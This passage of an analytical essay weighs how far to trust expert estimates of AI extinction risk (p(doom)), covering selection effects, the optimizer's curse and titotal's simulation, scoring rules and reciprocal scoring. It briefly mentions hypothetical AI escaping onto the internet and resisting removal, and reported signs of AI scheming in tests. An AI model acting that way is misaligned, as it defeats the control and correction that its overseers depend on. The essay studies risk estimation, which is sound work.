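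Narayanan and Kapoor present selection for persuasion and loyalty as plausible but don't measure it. The same kind of selection could plausibly favor low forecasts too. Bensinger described some circles where people look foolish for giving a p(doom) under 90%, and others where they look foolish for worrying about AI at all. He thought effective altruists had a social incentive to choose a middling figure, while among machine-learning researchers even 10% could sound crazy.

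A forecaster's scoring rule can also favour higher numbers. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Smaller underestimates can also be penalised more than comparable overestimates. If the true chance of an event is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%, the expected penalty for the error is about twice as large as when the true chance is 0.1% and the forecaster says 1%. A forecaster who can't decide between the two does best by reporting their average, 0.55%, which is over five times the lower figure. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a reason for forecasters to lean high, though they admit that forecasters may ignore the incentive when no one will score the forecast for decades. The effect is also too small to explain forecasts as high as 50%, since it only moves the forecast from 0.1% to 0.55% in this example.

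Someone who works at the careers charity 80,000 Hours told Sempere that they found the worried researchers' arguments persuasive, lowered the resulting estimate for the reasons Sempere gave, and ended near 5%. They realised that this discounting could itself encourage the researchers to give more extreme numbers. Suppose that listeners halve every estimate. A researcher who believes 20% has to say 40% for listeners to believe 20% too. If listeners catch on and divide by four, the researcher has to say 80%, and an honest colleague who says 20% leaves them believing 5%. If listeners then halved the estimates again, even 100% would be too low to convince them of 20%.

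Another participant in the discussion thought this incentive could exist but saw no sign of people acting on it. A third commenter offered a different explanation for the popularity of 5%, arguing that with so much uncertainty, reasonable estimates should range over many orders of magnitude. Hardly anyone says 0.1% or 0.001%, so "5%" may just be how people say they can't rule something out. If so, some of the moderate estimates are as uninformative as the extreme ones.

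### What companies and investors gain

AI companies have an interest in low estimates of the risk, since governments are more likely to restrict a product they think could kill everyone. Bensinger considered the machine-learning profession the most important source of selection, partly for this reason. The profession is much larger than the AI safety community, outsiders naturally look there for experts, and its members would rather not think of their work as dangerous.

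Many critics now believe the incentive is the opposite. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings of extinction advertise how powerful the technology is. Richard Seymour agrees in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), writing that insiders who warn of extinction mean that their own work is supremely important and needs enormous investment. According to Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, investors find the possibility of an apocalypse "surprisingly bullish".

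Both accounts can be partly right, because a doom forecast combines a claim that AI will be very powerful with a claim that nobody will be able to control it. A company profits when investors believe the first claim but loses if a government believes the second and stops the work. We should therefore expect companies to talk up what their systems can do and to add that the danger is manageable, at least in their own hands. A warning like Coxon's, that his former employers are behaving irresponsibly, fits this sales pitch badly. LeCun's reassurance doesn't fit it well either, since he thinks the technology is less revolutionary than its sellers suggest.

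Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they leave out the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk. They find those reasons less persuasive, and they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to use high estimates to justify restricting others' freedom. That may be a fair rule for deciding on laws, but it would be a bad way to estimate a probability, because someone who corrects only for upward biases will get too low an estimate whenever there are also downward ones.

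### Attempts to measure the effect

Surveys of experts can't easily show how strong these selection effects are, because the surveys are subject to them too. Bensinger (2021) sent the survey reported in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. He received 44 replies and warned that people's views might have affected whether they responded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raises a similar worry about a much larger survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts. Funders linked to effective altruism had supported AI Impacts, and some researchers suspected that this influenced how it framed the questions about extinction.

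The best test of Trammell's filter would be the one he imagined, which is to make randomly chosen people study the whole case and count how many believe it at the end. Nobody seems to have done this. The XPT paid forecasters to persuade one another over several months, and few changed their minds, but they weren't a random sample of the public.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and had each read a short passage chosen at random. Three of the four passages were warnings: one by Stuart Russell, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI. The fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to distinguish from chance. Since the readers hadn't chosen their passages,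 this is some evidence that the arguments are less persuasive to people who didn't seek them out. The evidence is limited because only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per passage, and a few minutes' reading amounts to at most one of Trammell's five rounds.

Field also found the gap between insiders and outsiders that the filter would produce. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, while academics averaged 3.27 and industry professionals 3.57. Many of the less worried experts didn't know basic terms from the safety literature. Of the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival.

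Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. If the filter is at work, the causation runs the other way, and people who found the first arguments weak never went on to learn the vocabulary. A one-time survey can't distinguish between these explanations. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks is also modest, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

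*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how opinions changed at a Harvard event. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave a short talk arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Of the roughly 180 attendees, 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their median estimate of the risk, assuming nobody restrains AI companies, rose from about 50% to about 70%. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

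The experts may have already taken the arguments into account, but then they should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers, and familiarity had no significant relationship with estimates before the talk. Afterwards the relationship was significant, and newcomers tended to be more worried than people who knew the subject well. The talk had apparently moved newcomers further than long familiarity with the arguments had moved the others. Still, everyone had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so people who had looked into the subject and lost interest were mostly absent. The newcomers may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker.

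Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested the arguments on people who hadn't sought them out. In four informal polls, about 570 Americans gave a p(doom), read one of eleven short arguments and then gave a p(doom) again. In the largest poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest kept it the same, for an average rise of about 1.3 percentage points. One of the eleven was a dummy argument claiming only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and respondents rated it the third most compelling argument that AI threatens humanity.

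Some of Grace and Young's polls, including the first, listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw these, 21 lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them. In the polls without counterarguments, estimates rose on average. The sample is small, but the reversal is what Sempere would expect if people mostly meet one side's arguments, and it suggests that Bensinger's advice to look up the other side can make a real difference to what a reader believes.

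## Why the top-ranked threat tends to be overestimated

A forecast can be exaggerated even without the influence of an audience or community. Suppose a researcher working alone estimates how likely each of many dangers is to destroy humanity, and reports the highest estimate. Some of her estimates will be too high and others too low. A danger she has overestimated is more likely to top her list, so the number she reports will tend to be too high even if her estimates are unbiased on average, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

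The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their simplest example, quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse*, someone compares three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is the true value plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one. Any single estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the option that looks best will be worth 0.85 less than estimated, on average.

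The disappointment shrinks as the real differences between the options grow relative to the errors in estimating them. Smith and Winkler corrected a mistake in their simulation of this in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). In the new figures, the expected disappointment falls from 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart to 0.07 when they are three units apart, and the chooser finds the best option 98% of the time instead of 73%.

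Despite the optimizer's curse, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet if all the estimates are equally noisy. The mistake, as the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) explains in *The optimizer's curse*, is to be too optimistic about the value of the chosen option. A researcher could be right to call AI the greatest threat to humanity and still give a probability that is far too high.

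### titotal's model of extinction threats

In June 2026 a blogger who writes as titotal applied the curse to rankings of extinction threats, such as the one in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. His post, *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, describes a simulation with four steps:

1. Draw 100 threats. Their true probabilities of causing extinction follow a power law with exponent 2 and a floor of 1 in 10 million, so threats that are ten times as dangerous are ten times as rare.
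2. Multiply each true probability by a random error. The errors are lognormal with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so about 68% of the estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth. Round any estimate above 100% down to 100%.
3. Rank the threats by their estimates and compare the top estimate with the true probability of that threat.
4. Repeat several thousand times.

The median overestimate was about 60,000-fold. The top threat typically appeared to have about a 1% chance of ending humanity when the real chance was about one in a million. In one run, the top estimate was 6.64% and the true chance was 0.00002%.

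titotal then changed the settings one at a time. With only ten threats the median overestimate fell to about 1,000-fold, and with 1,000 threats it rose to about a million-fold. Each extra order of magnitude of error multiplied it by roughly 100. Even when the simulated researcher underestimated every threat by an average factor of 1,000, she still overestimated the top one about tenfold. titotal could make the effect disappear, but only by combining several favourable settings, including a short list, smaller errors and a strong bias against predicting doom.

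The curse also inflates estimates for speculative threats more than for well-understood ones. titotal simulated 50 "grounded" threats, whose estimates had errors of one order of magnitude, and 50 "speculative" threats, whose estimates had errors of two. The true dangers of both groups came from the same distribution. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but the grounded threat was actually about four times as dangerous as the speculative one. Ord rated AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, which titotal points out is a smaller gap than error alone produced in the simulation. In this version, choosing the highest estimate is no longer the best policy. A commenter, MaxReith, noted that it can be better to pick the top grounded threat even when several speculative ones score higher.

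### The correction

Smith and Winkler also proposed a remedy, which Luke Muehlhauser presented on LessWrong in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011). The remedy is to write down how the true values are probably distributed before looking at the estimates, then use Bayes' rule to pull each estimate towards that prior.

For titotal's model we can do this by hand. Let *p* be the true probability of a threat and *q* the estimate of it, and take natural logarithms, *t* = ln *p* and *m* = ln *q*. Multiplying by an error then becomes adding one, so *m* = *t* + error, where the error is normal with mean zero and variance *s*². (A note on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell uses the same trick for the cost-effectiveness of charities, with a lognormal prior.)

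If the density of *p* is proportional to *p*⁻ᵃ, the density of *t* is proportional to exp(−(*a* − 1)*t*). Bayes' rule tells us to multiply this by the probability of the estimate given *t*, which is proportional to exp(−(*m* − *t*)²/2*s*²). Completing the square in the exponent gives

−(*a* − 1)*t* − (*m* − *t*)²/2*s*² = −(*t* − [*m* − (*a* − 1)*s*²])²/2*s*² + terms without *t*

So, given the estimate, *t* is normally distributed around *m* − (*a* − 1)*s*². Converting back from logarithms:

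median true probability = stated probability × exp(−(*a* − 1)*s*²)

The median is the best single guess at the true value on a logarithmic scale. But an estimate of how likely the disaster is should average over the possible true values, and the larger ones pull that average above the median. The average is the stated probability times exp(−(*a* − 3/2)*s*²). The table applies both formulas to a stated probability of 10%, the bottom of Hubinger's range, with *a* = 2. It leaves out the floor and the 100% cap on probabilities, neither of which matters much here.

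| Typical error | Multiply by (median) | 10% becomes | Multiply by (average) | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half an order of magnitude | about 1/4 | 2.7% | about 1/2 | 5% |
| One order of magnitude | about 1/200 | 0.05% | about 1/14 | 0.7% |

The correction grows very quickly because the formula squares the error. For an error of two orders of magnitude, titotal's default, the median formula divides the estimate by about 1.6 billion. A stated 10% would become 6 in 100 billion, which is far below the model's floor of 1 in 10 million, so the simple formula no longer applies.

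At that point the floor largely determines the answer. If a researcher states a probability of 1%, the median true probability is about 1 in 3 million with titotal's floor, about 1 in 40,000 with a floor of 1 in 100,000, and about 1 in 165 million with a floor of 1 in a billion. With titotal's floor, the average is about 1 in 85,000, over thirty times the median.

titotal writes that the floor doesn't affect the size of the overestimate. That is true in his simulation, because lowering every true probability a hundredfold also lowers every simulated estimate a hundredfold. But Hubinger's estimate stays at 10% whatever floor a modeller chooses. We therefore can't correct a real forecast by dividing it by 50,000, and titotal himself says that his model isn't rigorous enough to justify a precise number.

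### What coming top adds

The formula uses only the stated probability, the prior and the size of the error, so a threat with a stated probability of 1% gets the same correction whether it ranked first out of 1,000 or was the only one assessed. titotal's overestimates grow with the number of threats because a longer list tends to have a higher top estimate, which needs a larger correction.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proves that this holds generally when the selection acts jointly on the true values and their estimates, as when an analyst draws many cases from one population and keeps those with high scores. The posterior distribution is then the same with or without the selection. A 2026 version of the paper simulated 10,000 experiments. Among those selected for their high scores, the raw estimates were too high on average and the corrected ones were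 not, however strict the selection, though the simulated analyst knew the correct prior.

titotal argues that the fact that a threat came top is itself strong evidence that it is overrated. That is a good warning to someone who takes estimates at face value. Someone who has already applied the prior shouldn't apply a second discount for the ranking.

On another point, titotal concedes too much by accepting that the curse wouldn't affect someone who picked a single threat at random. He replies that nobody picks AI that way, since people are asked about AI because others ranked it highly. But if his prior is right, how the threat was picked hardly matters. Someone who has only ever thought about AI and arrives at 10% should cut that number as much as someone who ranked a hundred threats.

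The exception is when a researcher's errors are correlated, because we can then learn something from her other estimates. A person who gives high probabilities to asteroids, volcanoes and alien invasion has probably overestimated the risk from AI too. Shared errors also weaken the curse, since a threat can't overtake another if both estimates are wrong by the same factor. titotal left correlation out of the model and says that including it would probably reduce the overestimate.

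So the disagreement is about the prior (how dangerous we should expect a threat to be before we study it) and how large the estimation errors are.

### Where the prior comes from

titotal chose a power law because many measures of danger roughly follow one, including the sizes of earthquakes, the energy of asteroid impacts and the deaths in wars and terrorist attacks. He calls this "not a super strong argument". Such patterns compare small earthquakes with large earthquakes, whereas his model compares earthquakes with pandemics and AI. If his conclusion is wrong, he expects the power law to be the reason.

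Under the default settings, any given threat has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of having a true probability above 1%. A researcher who accepted this prior would be 99.9% sure, before studying any of her 100 threats, that none was that dangerous. The average true probability is about 1.6 in a million. A critic using Laplace's rule would need a record of about 620,000 failed warnings to get an average that low.

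Jack_S, another commenter, objected that the model assumes from the start that high-probability threats barely exist. titotal generally answers complaints about his assumptions by saying that every estimate of extinction risk depends on a model with little data behind it, so anyone who rejects his model for that reason should reject their own too. This is a fair reply to people who quote p(doom) to two digits, but it supports having less confidence in any number, not lowering the estimate to one in a million.

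The most detailed exchange was with dan.pandori, who thought the choice of settings fully explained the result. The true probabilities in titotal's example covered only about two orders of magnitude, while the errors covered about eight. titotal responded by rerunning the model with the exponent lowered to 1.5 and the errors to 1.5 orders of magnitude. In that run, the most dangerous threat was seven orders of magnitude more dangerous than the least, and the top estimate was still about 10,000 times too high. The median overestimate over many such runs was more than 100-fold. dan.pandori later admitted that the case for smaller errors was weak and that the objection was mostly a feeling that a model with such silly results was probably wrong.

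This exchange supports titotal's claim that the top estimate is probably too high, but it also shows that the calculated size of the overestimate deserves little weight. A modest change in two settings that no one can measure reduced it from about 60,000 to somewhere above 100.

In other fields, people can estimate the prior. *On Post-Selection Inference in A/B Tests* (2019) deals with companies that test two versions of a web page and keep the better one. It describes the choice of prior as the main difficulty, but a company can partly solve this with the results of its earlier tests.

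Tweedie's formula can correct an estimate without the true values. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) gives it for errors with a variance of one, where the corrected estimate is the original estimate plus the slope, at that point, of the logarithm of the density of all the estimates. For other variances, the formula multiplies the slope by *s*². In titotal's model, well above the floor, the slope is −(*a* − 1), which gives the same correction as before.

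For extinction threats, we would need a large collection of estimates and a good idea of their errors. One review, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, found 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. That is far too few to show the shape of a distribution, especially since many concern the same hazard.

The number 13 is also relevant to titotal's assumption of 100 threats. He argues that the published lists are too short because they omit threats that somebody dismissed after a quick calculation, such as self-replicating nanomachines, which would have been listed if the calculation had gone the other way. This seems right, but nobody knows how many such threats there were. In his simulation, using 100 threats instead of ten changes the overestimate by a factor of about 60. The number of threats makes no difference to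 someone who corrects a stated probability using a prior.

### How large the errors are

titotal takes his error of two orders of magnitude from the spread of answers in expert surveys, where the highest and lowest can differ by eleven orders of magnitude. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, he compares this with guessing the population of Tanzania. Someone who knows nothing about the country still knows that 20 billion is absurd and that Tanzania is not a microstate, which leaves about five orders of magnitude. There are no similar limits on a guess about extinction.

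However, the spread of answers is an imperfect guide to the error. If everyone makes the same mistake, the error is larger than the spread. If most people are roughly right and a few give wild answers, the typical error is smaller than the spread. dan.pandori also pointed out that combining many estimates gives a less noisy one if their errors are at least partly independent.

The formula discounts an average estimate less when the individual errors are independent. Suppose four people each make errors of one order of magnitude, and the average of their estimates on a logarithmic scale is 10%. If their errors are independent, the average has a quarter of the variance of a single estimate, so its error is half an order of magnitude and the median true probability is 2.7%. If all four made the same error, the median is still 0.05%. In this example, the answer therefore differs about fiftyfold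 depending on whether the people who fear AI formed their views independently.

titotal thinks they mostly did not. His model usually gives a different winner each time he runs it, while real rankings keep putting AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases near the top. He explains this by the history of a small community. Yudkowsky, who in 1999 considered a war fought with nanotechnology the greatest threat, turned to AI in the early 2000s. His ideas influenced the effective altruists, whose rankings then influenced everyone else. With different founders, titotal suggests, the same community might now be estimating the friendliness of aliens. He admits that it is harder to tell such a story about nuclear war.

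Jack_S replied that this is an extraordinary claim and needs much more evidence. It would mean that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, along with Chinese academics and specialists in unrelated fields, had all absorbed one group's mistake without judging the arguments. Jack_S thinks several people identified the danger independently, often long before anyone ranked or quantified it.

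Both could be partly right. Hinton and Bengio don't rely on Yudkowsky to understand neural networks, so any errors they make about the technology are probably independent of his. They could still share his errors about later steps in the argument, such as how an AI would defeat all human resistance, where none of them has much experience. Agreement among four worried experts would then be stronger evidence than one expert's opinion, but weaker than four independent opinions.

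titotal also searched for signs that people who estimate extinction risk already correct for weak evidence, and found none. GiveWell does this in at least one case. It reduces its estimate of the benefits of deworming children about eightfold, because the estimate relies heavily on a single trial. titotal asks what reduction would suit a forecast supported by no trials at all. He allows that some forecasters may reduce their numbers informally, for example from 20% to 5% out of modesty, but doubts that they do so by the right amount.

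### Evidence about AI in particular

A prior based on all threats, including earthquakes and wars, may be a poor guide to AI. Jim Buhler, who also commented on the post, raised a similar problem about charitable projects. Someone who has compared many global health programmes knows that few are extraordinarily effective, so a surprising result from a poorly studied one is probably a mistake. But Buhler saw no reason to expect a project against existential risks to be about as effective as the average health programme, so he saw no reason to adjust its estimate towards that average.

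titotal's reply to people who say that their threat is special is that the correction depends on how uncertain they are, and that very few threats justify enough certainty to escape it. He is especially suspicious of confidence based on theory. Debate about a drug ends when enough trials agree, he argues, but no trial can directly test the probability of extinction. He cites the lack of convergence in the XPT as support.

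Evidence about AI can still matter in two ways. It can reduce the error, which has a large effect because the error is squared in the calculation. It can also change the prior, if it shows that AI belongs to a more dangerous class of threats than the typical item on a list of 100. Jack_S pointed to AI's growing ability to attack computer systems and help design pathogens, and to signs of scheming in tests. This doesn't establish the probability of extinction, but few other threats on such a list have comparable evidence, which is a reason not to treat AI as a random draw from titotal's distribution.

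Another commenter, Daniel_Friedrich, asked where in his reasoning he should apply the correction. His p(doom) was a sum over several scenarios, and to lower it 50,000-fold he would have to become nearly certain, for instance, that machines as capable as humans are impossibly hard to build. That prediction runs against current trends, and it seemed odd to him that an argument for modesty should require such confidence about technology.

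For the true probability of catastrophe to be one in a million, at least one step towards it must be very unlikely, or several must be fairly unlikely. A sceptic could answer that a person can distrust the total without knowing which step is wrong, as an accountant can doubt a surprising profit before finding the mistake. Someone who lowers a 10% estimate to 5% or 1% because of the curse can leave that question open, but lowering it to one in a million also makes a strong claim about AI. The curse gives no evidence for that claim beyond the prior the modeller chose.

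## The argument that no probability of AI catastrophe can be justified

titotal's correction needs two numbers that nobody can measure, the spread of the true dangers and the size of the errors. Narayanan and Kapoor think the trouble goes deeper. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they don't replace high forecasts with low ones. They argue that governments shouldn't rely on any of them, because nobody can give a sceptic a good reason to prefer 10% to 1% or 0.01%.

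They write that if the two of them announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for evidence, and that readers should ask the same of a p(doom). They object to basing laws on these particular numbers, but not to giving probabilities to unique events in principle or to forecasting AI risk as an academic exercise.

### Three ways to justify a number

A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by asking for trust in her judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for AI.

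Insurers estimate a driver's risk by induction, from how often similar drivers crashed, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. The choice of comparison is harder in politics. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

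If AI has no reference class, that is as much a problem for Shermer as for Christiano, because a long run of failed prophecies can't justify a low prior for AI catastrophe. Neither can titotal's comparison with earthquakes and wars. A sceptic can't consistently claim both that past cases are similar enough to show that the risk is low and that they are too different to show anything. Narayanan and Kapoor take the second position, though they also say that comparability is a matter of degree. If so, a poor reference class should still count as weak evidence.

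Their example of successful deduction is estimating the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, which show how impact frequency falls as energy rises. They extend that relationship to impacts larger than any they have observed. Data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics indicate how large an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The estimated frequency of impacts above that size gives the risk.

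A disaster can be unprecedented and still have a well-founded probability. We can calculate the risk from asteroids because they follow physical laws that we understand, but the risk from AI depends on future inventions and on how people govern them. Some researchers have estimated how much computation a human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain. They also have to guess how much computation a brain does, and even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control the AI.

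A reader of the essay pointed out another difference between asteroids and AI. We can calculate the risk from asteroids assuming nobody tries to deflect one, and then estimate how much a defence would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their products controllable anyway.

The remaining basis for a probability is personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons forecasters gave in the XPT and found speculation of the kind anyone might offer, such as the possibility that an AI would cool the planet to make its computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity. They argue that training in forecasting can't make up for a lack of evidence. But a forecaster who can't explain her number might still earn trust by having been right about other things.

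### How many questions would expose an exaggerator

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and another puts it at one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use their track records to choose between them, because the usual scores barely change when a forecaster exaggerates the chance of rare events.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores zero under both.

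| Forecast | Log score, no event | Log score, event | Brier score, no event | Brier score, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.01 | −4.6 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 1 in a million | −0.000001 | −13.8 | 0.000000000001 | almost 1 |

When nothing happens, which is nearly always, saying 1% instead of one in a million costs very little.

To estimate how many questions it would take to detect the exaggeration, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G. Both know the true probability of every event, but G never gives a forecast below 1%. The forecasters answer different sets of questions, and the true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to answer about 100 million questions for F to have a 95% chance of the better result under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

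We can reconstruct the calculation by calling G's floor ε, so that ε = 0.01. G does worse only on questions whose true probability is below ε. Averaged over all questions, her expected loss is about ε²/4 under the logarithmic score, or 0.000025, and ε³/3 under the Brier score, or 0.0000003. Luck moves the score on a single question by far more, typically by 0.5 and 0.2. Luck in the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so the number needed grows as 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. With ε = 0.01, these are 10⁸ and 10¹². (Both figures leave out constant factors. Including them gives about two billion and two trillion.)

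These huge numbers depend on the test's design. Most of the luck comes from questions on which F and G would have given the same forecast. If both answered the same questions, that luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either score.

The even spread from 0 to 1 matters more, because only one question in a hundred is then about something less than 1% likely. A tester could catch G by asking only about rare events. Suppose the forecaster answers 300 such questions, all unrelated, says 1% each time, and none of the events happens. If 1% were the right rate, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the right rate were one in a million, it would be almost certain. The result therefore favours one in a million over 1% by about 20 to 1. If a forecaster never went below 10%, 29 such questions would give equally strong evidence against that rate.

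So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call a systematic overestimate of tail risks "empirically undetectable". But nobody is going to run a test long enough to check very low rates. It would take about 30,000 questions without a hit to count strongly against a rate of one in 10,000, and about three million for a rate of one in a million.

Even a perfect result wouldn't show that a forecast of extinction is sound. A forecaster can do well on other rare events by looking up how often dams fail or heads of government die in office, but she has no such record for superintelligent machines killing everyone. A poor result wouldn't refute the forecast either, because someone who says 1% about every unlikely event may still have a good reason to worry about AI. Asking only about AI disasters wouldn't solve the problem, because the outcomes might all depend on whether people can control the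 same few systems. If so, 300 questions that resolved without a disaster would be much weaker evidence than 300 independent ones.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Forecasts of extinction also can't be scored after the fact. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed an alternative in *Reciprocal Scoring*. The organizers divide forecasters with good records into separate groups, and each forecaster earns more the closer her forecast is to another group's median. The XPT used this method.

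The danger is that everyone agrees on an answer that took little effort. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. They could all say zero, or all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing only their own answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and expect it to lead everyone to the same number, they do best by modelling seriously too.

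Karger and colleagues tested the idea on 1,284 online participants, who made forecasts about three and a half weeks ahead on ten questions, covering topics such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices. They offered one group prizes for coming close to the real outcome and another group prizes for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win prizes only by lottery. On the main measure, people trying to match the superforecasters were as accurate as people trying to match the real outcome, and both groups were more accurate than the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the group trying to match the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group trying to match the outcome.

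Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the method works on questions like these. They doubt that it works for AI risk, because it assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that forecasters have no easier way to predict one another. If there is little evidence to find, effort won't help much. The organizers of the XPT have also published its median forecasts, which gives forecasters an easier way to predict one another. Participants in a future tournament could start from those medians and adjust them slightly, and their estimates would converge even if no one had learned anything about the risk.

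The mathematical model that Karger and colleagues use has the same weakness. It assumes that each forecaster sees the truth plus independent random noise, so the errors tend to cancel. If everyone's information contained the same error, the forecasts would cluster around the wrong number, and a forecaster who noticed and corrected the error would lose prize money. Karger and colleagues know that expecting others to be biased can distort forecasts, and they recommend choosing people with strong records, but we don't know whether strong records predict accuracy on AI extinction.

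Reciprocal scoring can give people a reason to think hard, but it can't supply missing evidence. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend it for long-range scenarios that are hard to score in the ordinary way. They argue that it would be worth using even if the gains were modest and helped only with planning one to five years ahead.

### Whether events can correct a p(doom)

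The Cosmos Institute argues in *Not Even Wrong* that nothing could show a p(doom) to be mistaken. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish records to estimate that 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. If he had doubled the figure, the next year's records would have shown that it was wrong. But if someone's p(doom) is 30% and AI goes well, they can say they gave that outcome a 70% chance.

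The same is true of any single forecast between 0% and 100%, including a 30% chance of rain. The Cosmos Institute replies that we can check a forecaster's calibration over hundreds of everyday questions, but that nobody has hundreds of forecasts similar to a p(doom). It argues that even a p(doom) that matched the true risk would do so by luck.

However, a p(doom) can be partly checked against other forecasts. Imagine a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.01%. She also gives a 1% chance that an AI will escape onto the internet and resist removal for a month, and says such an escape would raise her estimate to 5%. These numbers are inconsistent, because the escape alone should contribute 1% × 5%, or 0.05%, which is five times her total. If the escape happened, her forecasting record would suffer too. But the 5% would still be a personal judgment. The Cosmos Institute makes this point by comparing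 AI with Covid, where epidemiologists fed hospital data into models and could then check the models against deaths. No such model connects what we observe in today's AI systems to the probability of extinction.

A more technical version of the objection applies even to a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power. Suppose such a reasoner considers two worldviews, one that implies a 50% chance of catastrophe and one that implies 1%. If both gave the same probability to everything that has happened so far, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and the evidence can't favour either. Someone who started 90% confident in the first worldview would still put the chance of catastrophe at about 45%, and someone who started 10% confident in it would still put it at about 6%. Choosing the simpler worldview wouldn't resolve the disagreement either, because which one looks simpler depends on the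 concepts used to describe them.

One reply is that we can learn about an unprecedented event from everything else we know. If astronomers on a planet that had never been struck saw a moon-sized object heading for it, they could be nearly certain of extinction. Defenders of the objection accept this example because the astronomers agree about how gravity and collisions work, whereas people who disagree about AI risk disagree about how AI would cause a catastrophe.

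That is a real difference, but the two worldviews would rarely make identical predictions about everything short of the catastrophe, and small differences in how well they predict ordinary events can remove most of a large disagreement. If ten independent developments occur, and the worried view had given each a 60% chance while the other had given it 40%, the likelihood ratio is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The two people's estimates then move from 45% and 6% to about 50% and 43%.

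The objection still applies to the last step. Two people could agree about how fast AI will improve and how it will spread, and disagree only about whether a superintelligence would turn on us. Events that they both expected can't settle that disagreement. They may also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. If an AI finds hundreds of security flaws, one may see a dangerous ability and the other a useful tool for fixing software. It would help if they agreed in advance on which observations should raise or lower their estimates.

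Narayanan and Kapoor have since made claims that can be checked against events. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they repeated that AI risk probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations", but they also argued that an AI that took its instructions too literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, disputes six of their theses in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including the similarly testable claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict limits on the speed of progress.

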